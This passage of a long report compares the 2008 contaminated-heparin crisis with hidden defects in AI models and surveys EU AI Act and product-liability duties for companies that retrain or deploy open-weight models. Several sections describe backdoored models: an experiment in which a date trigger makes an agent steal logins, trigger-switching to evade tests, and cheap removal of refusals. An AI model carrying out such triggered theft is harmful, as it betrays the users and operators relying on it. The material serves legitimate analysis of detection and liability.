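The evidence that OSCS caused the reactions is much stronger than the evidence for any particular death toll. NEJM Clinician reports that of the 130 reactions for which investigators had batch information, 98.5% occurred in clinics that had contaminated heparin on site. HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* reports that all 13 suspect batches in a laboratory study contained OSCS. Experiments on human plasma and on pigs showed that OSCS activates kallikrein, an enzyme that releases bradykinin.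 Bradykinin widens blood vessels and can make blood pressure collapse.

Yet most people who received contaminated heparin probably had no reaction. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* estimates that manufacturers distributed millions of contaminated doses, while doctors reported only hundreds of reactions. It infers that patients needed some additional susceptibility to react. OSCS resembled a conditional defect in that a trial on a few dozen patients could easily have missed it.

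Even a laboratory test for the harmful effect could have missed it if the test used too high a concentration. The Hospitalist reports that contaminated heparin activated kallikrein in plasma at 2.5 and 25 micrograms per millilitre but not at 250.

### Why the clotting test passed a counterfeit

The old test measured how much a sample delayed clotting in plasma, the liquid part of blood. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) points out that the test's designers assumed any contaminant would dilute the heparin and weaken this effect. Water and ordinary chondroitin sulfate would, but OSCS also delays clotting.

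Heparin slows clotting by attaching to a blood protein called antithrombin, and together they block two clotting enzymes, factor Xa and factor IIa. The contaminant, OSCS, also slows clotting, but it acts largely through another protein, heparin cofactor II, and has little effect through antithrombin. The clotting test could not distinguish between the two routes because plasma contains both proteins and the test measured only the resulting delay in clotting.

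Hogwood, Naggi and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, measured heparin and OSCS from contaminated batches with both old and new tests. The last column of the table gives the estimated result for a mixture of 80% heparin and 20% OSCS, assuming that their effects add together. All figures are in international units per milligram.

| Test | Heparin | OSCS | Mixture |
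|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting in sheep plasma | 226 | 181 | 217 |
| Clotting in human plasma | 209 | 56 | 178 |
| Blocking factor Xa through antithrombin | 214 | 5.7 | 172 |
| Blocking factor IIa through antithrombin | 209 | 4.9 | 168 |

In the sheep plasma test, replacing a fifth of the heparin with OSCS lowers the result by only 4%. The margin of error for pure heparin ran from 219 to 233, so the mixture would look like a slightly weak but genuine batch. The tests that use antithrombin show a drop of almost 20%, because they register hardly any activity from OSCS.

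A better strength test would not have been enough, because a manufacturer could hide part of the 20% drop by starting with unusually strong heparin, and natural heparin varies from batch to batch. Laboratories also needed a way to check what the sample was made of.

### Two ways to see the contaminant

In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technician identifies the molecules in a dissolved sample by placing it in a strong magnet and sending radio pulses through it. The hydrogen atoms respond at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them, so each kind of molecule produces its own pattern of peaks. Heparin has a peak at 2.05 on the standard scale, while OSCS produces a separate one at about 2.15. A sample with both peaks is contaminated, even if it prevents clotting well.

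Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by pulling them through a very narrow tube with an electric field. OSCS has about four sulfate groups on each pair of sugar units, while heparin usually has three. The extra groups give OSCS more negative charge, so it travels at a different speed and shows up separately from heparin.

By late February 2008, FDA scientists could distinguish contaminated batches from clean ones. The agency published both methods for doing so on March 6 and identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) on March 17. Researchers confirmed this by making OSCS and matching it to the contaminant. That check matters because two of the outside scientists who helped the FDA were paid consultants to companies associated with contaminated heparin. GAO criticised the agency for not considering this conflict of interest beforehand.

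After the methods became public, the search went quickly. By late April, regulators knew of contaminated heparin in 11 countries.

### New tests for every batch

American law requires heparin to meet the standard set by the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a body that publishes tests for drugs. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, describe how USP changed the standard in three stages:

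- In 2008, about three months after the FDA asked for help, it added NMR and capillary electrophoresis.
- In October 2009 it replaced the clotting test with the tests based on antithrombin. It also replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography, which separates molecules as they pass through a column and can detect as little as 0.1% OSCS.
- In May 2014 it tightened the limits on other impurities and added limits on the size of heparin molecules.

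Few factory technicians could interpret a full NMR pattern, so USP's experts simplified the task. The technician looks for five groups of peaks that heparin should have, then checks several regions that should be empty. A peak in one of those regions is a warning even if nobody recognises the substance that caused it.

The FDA now requires laboratory results for every batch of heparin that enters the American market. It also tested imports itself, and by June 2010 it had collected 141 samples and found OSCS in three, one of them after the crisis was officially over.

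Researchers disagree about how well the new tests would catch a different contaminant. Devlin and colleagues warn that methods aimed at OSCS may offer poor protection against other substances. Szajek and colleagues do not think another contaminant could get past the new standard, but several of them worked for USP, the FDA or Baxter and were judging their own organisations' work. The empty regions on the NMR pattern give some protection against unexpected contaminants. But a counterfeiter who knows the tests could look for a substance that passes them, as an adaptive attacker does with a filter.

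Enforcement was less thorough than the chemical analysis. Two Chinese consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access in 2008, but the agency recorded "no action indicated" for both. According to the 2016 House letter, poor communication within the FDA also delayed import restrictions on more than 20 Chinese companies by four years.

### The verdict against Baxter

Steven Johansen, 63, from Illinois, received low doses of contaminated heparin in December 2007 and then a higher dose of Baxter's heparin in hospital. He died there on December 13, five weeks before the first recall. In June 2011 a Cook County jury awarded his estate $625,000 (Macdonald, 2011, *Baxter ordered to pay compensation in heparin case*).

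The Johansen case, in which SPL was a co-defendant, produced the first verdict in hundreds of lawsuits against Baxter and SPL, according to the Daily Herald's *Jury awards estate of man given contaminated drug*. Securing Industry's *Baxter loses first heparin lawsuit* reports that a federal court in Ohio was to hear many of the other claims together.

Baxter had to pay even though it had not added the OSCS and routine tests could not have revealed it. One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a company can be held responsible for a hidden defect in an ingredient it bought, even when whoever caused the defect is beyond the court's reach. *House Committee Asks FDA for More Info on Contaminated Heparin Investigations* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA had closed its investigations by March 2017.

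SPL could not safely assume that Baxter would take all the blame, because the rulings on asbestos and solvents do not protect a supplier whose material was itself contaminated.

### Could a test of a model do as much?

The OSCS test is powerful because it measures what a sample contains. The contaminant produces the same peak whoever receives the drug, so a laboratory doesn't have to recreate the conditions for a patient's reaction. NMR can also detect OSCS at 0.25%, nearly 80 times less than the 19.3% in one contaminated batch that researchers studied.

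No test for conditional defects in models has that power yet. Such a defect is spread across billions of weights that the model also uses for normal tasks, and researchers have found no pattern in the weights that all defects share. Microsoft's scanner comes closest for one kind of planted behaviour, but it misses some models poisoned in that way.

A tester who knows the trigger can do much better. Someone who suspected the date trigger in *SilentCall* could set the date to 2026, give the agent two tasks and watch its commands. At the 99.6% theft rate in that experiment, two independent runs would both miss the theft less than once in 60,000 tries. The test is short enough for an intermediary to run on every model it downloads.

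But an attacker could train the next model to respond to 2027, and the same test would not detect it. A heparin counterfeiter has less freedom, because any new substance must still produce heparin's peaks and no peaks in the regions where heparin has none.

Knowing the trigger helps less with a weak defect like the one CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1, which takes hundreds of runs to confirm. Even then, a company learns only that the model writes vulnerable code more often when the trigger is present, and it still has to check each program for flaws.

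Laboratories can also compare every batch with a reference sample of pure heparin, but nobody has a reference copy of Qwen or DeepSeek that is known to be free of defects. The nearest equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters it. A hospital can compute the hash of the weights it downloaded and compare it with the developer's. A match shows that nobody tampered with the file on the way, but the hashes would also match if the developer's original was defective.

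## European duties for those who modify or sell another company's model

The verdict against Baxter held it responsible for an ingredient it had bought. Two European laws raise the same issue for anyone who builds on another company's AI model. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what companies must do when they supply or use AI. The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people harmed by a defective product. The two laws have different tests for when a company that changes someone else's model becomes responsible for it, so a company can be responsible under one law but not the other.

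### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

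The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider too, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

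A common estimate of training computation is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each word fragment and *D* is the number of fragments in the training text. Processing a fragment takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. The table compares that training with two retraining projects, assuming each example contains 1,000 fragments.

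| | Word fragments | Operations | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | |
| Threshold (one third) | 4.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | |
| 460,000 examples, as for MAI-DS-R1 | 460 million | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | About 11,000 times |
| 15,000 examples, as for RealSafe-R1 | 15 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | About 330,000 times |

Going through the examples several times, as trainers often do, would not bring either project anywhere near the threshold.

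A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for others. The compute for the 15-million-fragment project would be one ten-thousandth of the lower threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

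Anysphere may be one of the exceptions. Training the original Kimi model reportedly took only about a quarter of the computation used to make Composer 2. If Anysphere used the other three quarters to modify Kimi, it used three times the original computation, or nine times the threshold. Anysphere would then be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU.

A company in that position has to document only its own changes and training data. If it is based outside the EU, it generally also needs a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version counts as having it too, and the company would also have to notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

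Some companies become a model's provider without retraining it. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, the European Commission (2025) considers the provider to be whoever builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. Intermediaries therefore need to read the licence before they download a model.

The licence also affects how much information an intermediary can demand. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to give documentation to companies that build on those models. But a developer loses this exemption if its licence requires large users to negotiate separate terms, as some recent Chinese licences do.

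Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The one-third rule appears to be unchanged by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to the rule. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

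### Is computation a sensible measure?

The best argument for the rule is that a company can work out before modifying a model whether it will become a provider. The amount of computation it uses is also a reasonable guide to how much there is to document, since a company that adds a thousand examples has little to report about copyright or training data. Because the threshold is relative to the computation used in the original training, the rule also treats people who modify small and large models alike.

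The size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect on safety. In STAR-1, training on about 1,000 examples made models much safer. In *SilentCall*, a similar number was usually enough to plant the login theft. The House committees cite an estimate that removing most of a GLM model's refusals cost only about $4,400.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself. It would turn thousands of small companies and hobbyists into providers, and most of them would have to give regulators paperwork about training data but would not have to test whether their models still refuse harmful requests. A more useful rule would require anyone who supplies a retrained model commercially to run the same safety tests before and after retraining and publish both sets of results. For a small model, the tests could cost more than the retraining, but the company should be running them anyway.

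The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act against dangerous changes that take little computation. The one-third figure is only an indicator of the underlying criterion, which is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission could argue that stripping the refusals from a very capable model meets that criterion. Until it does, companies will probably rely on the figure, particularly since the FAQ presents it as the condition itself. The Commission also says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

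### How a reseller or hospital becomes the provider

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems. A system is the finished software built around a model, such as the assistant at Saint-Luc. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

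- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a software company sells an assistant for drafting letters, and a hospital tells its doctors to use it to recommend diagnoses. If such diagnostic software is a high-risk medical device, the hospital has become the provider, even though it hasn't changed the code or the weights.

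The result depends heavily on how the seller described its product. Under draft guidance that Mayer Brown summarises, a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if the seller markets it as broadly applicable without excluding them. The seller would then already be the provider. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to exclude medical use in writing, as Microsoft did for MAI-DS-R1.

When the role of provider passes to someone else, Article 25, as amended in July, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. This could help an intermediary, but the original provider doesn't have to do any of it if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores that exclusion therefore takes on the provider's duties without being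 entitled to the information.

Another part of the article is hard to apply to open-weight models. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier of the AI model inside it that sets out what information and assistance the supplier will give. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. A hospital that built a high-risk system on Qwen would apparently need such an agreement with Alibaba. Like Airbnb and DoorDash, a hospital that only downloads the weights is unlikely to have one. It's unclear whether a standard licence could meet the requirement.

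Companies still have time to resolve this because the July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2, 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2, 2028. A system already in service by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although Mayer Brown considers it unclear how this applies to public authorities. An institution could therefore put a system into service before the relevant date, avoid significant design changes and stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

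### Liability without fault

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

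Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, but information, such as e-books or source code on its own, does not. The directive does not mention model weights, so a developer could argue that they are only information. A company that sells a working assistant would struggle to make that argument.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. The position of Alibaba and DeepSeek is less certain, because they are businesses and the directive covers commercial supply even when it is free of charge. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional who also builds software, suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a business context matters more than whether the software is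 free, but is not sure.

If an intermediary builds an exempt model into a commercial product, an injured person can hold the intermediary liable for the model's defects, but not the model's developer. If the developer also acted commercially, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A Belgian patient would usually find it much easier to sue a Belgian software company than a developer in Hangzhou.

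The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses their money. The directive would cover an overdose caused by a faulty summary but not the leak of a psychiatric record, though the patient might have a claim under data protection law. A business could not use the directive to recover losses from insecure code, because only individuals can claim.

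Written disclaimers have less effect here than under the AI Act. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must consider a product's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones. A contract cannot limit what an injured person may claim either, so the cloud terms that make customers responsible for a model's output don't bind the patient, though they may determine which company ultimately bears the cost.

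### When retraining creates a new product

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

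This test depends on what the change does, regardless of how much computation it used. Retraining that accidentally weakened a model's refusals could meet both conditions while using 1/330,000 of the computation set as the AI Act's threshold. Retraining that only made the model safer might meet neither, unless it created a new hazard, such as making the model refuse a doctor's urgent question about an overdose.

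The new rules don't cover the original R1, because DeepSeek released it before December 2026. They would cover a substantially modified version that a company first sold in 2027, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

### What an injured patient has to prove

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A patient would struggle to show why 235 billion weights produced one wrong dose. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

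- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company does not.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
- If the defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it did so in this case.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

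The directive lists machine learning among the complexities courts should consider. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works, but the company can contest every presumption. To contest them convincingly, it would need records of which weights, filter and instructions produced the answer.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties weakens one of these presumptions. Until those duties apply, a patient cannot point to a breach of them as a sign that the software was defective.

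A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test sets no maximum failure rate, so courts will have to decide what people may expect of an AI assistant that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and whether to compare it with other software or with a doctor working while tired.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. Baxter would probably have failed this test, because laboratories already had the methods that later revealed OSCS but had not applied them. A company that missed a widely published jailbreak would fail too. The defence is most plausible for a planted trigger that no existing scanner could find. Member states may restrict the defence for particular types of product.

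### A host, a retrainer and a hospital

| | General-purpose model rules | High-risk system rules | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that only adds a filter | Normally not a provider | Provider if it sells a high-risk system under its own name | Liable for a defective filter, and for products it brands as its own |
| Company that retrains the model | Provider if it uses more than a third of the original computation | Provider if it builds or substantially modifies a high-risk system | Liable as manufacturer if the change is substantial |
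| Hospital that uses the model | Normally not a provider | Provider if it builds a high-risk system or repurposes another system as one | Possibly liable for a system it built, usually not for one it bought |

The host has the fewest duties under the AI Act, because filtering does not change the model's weights. But the filter is itself software, and courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. If a host's filter let through instructions that led to an injury, the victim could cite the host's advertising as evidence of what people were entitled to expect. Advertising that a filter catches "up to 88%" of harmful content implies that some will get through, which might help the host. The host could also be liable as an importer if it was the first to supply a foreign model commercially in the EU.

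Hosts can remain liable after the sale. A company that can still update its software is liable for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply security updates the product needs. If an attacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

The hardest problem for a company that retrains a model is separating its own work from the developer's. A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the damage came from a part of the product that its modification did not affect. For example, someone who replaces a car's brakes can show that the steering failed. Retraining can adjust weights throughout the model, so a company would find it very hard to show that a particular answer came from an unaffected part. Its best evidence would be test results from before and after retraining.

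A hospital that buys a finished assistant is not its manufacturer. Injured patients could claim against the software company under the directive, or against the hospital under national negligence and contract law, which the directive leaves in place. The software company would be no less liable to the patient if a doctor overlooked the wrong dose.

Saint-Luc is in a different position because it assembled its own assistant. Under the directive, someone who develops a product for their own use can be a manufacturer, and publicly financed services can count as commercial. The assistant was in use before December 2026, so the old rules apply for now. But a substantial software update counts as putting a new product into service, and replacing Qwen with another model might be such an update.

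Keeping a heavily retrained model in-house would not by itself exempt the hospital from the general-purpose rules. A model used internally can count as being on the market if it is essential to a service for other people. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the rules exclude models they keep in-house. Still, almost no hospital is likely to retrain a model heavily enough to reach the computation threshold.

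### Unfinished law in Europe

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states are adopting at different speeds. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament passed its version on October 8, 2026, and the government published it on October 27. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament on October 23 and took comments until November 12, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 4. An Austrian patient injured by new software might therefore have to rely at first on the old law, and lawyers disputed whether that law treated software as a product.

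The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

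### Two American lawsuits

In the United States, state law mostly governs product liability, and companies further down the supply chain can rely on warnings and doctrines like those in the asbestos and solvent cases. Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue product liability claims over the app's design, including one against Google as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

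*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to an intermediary's situation. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley said that employers using it had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he sued Workday for discrimination instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Neither case involved a downloaded open-weight model, and both rulings decided only that the claims could proceed. Mobley could not have brought his claim under the new European directive, which does not cover discrimination.
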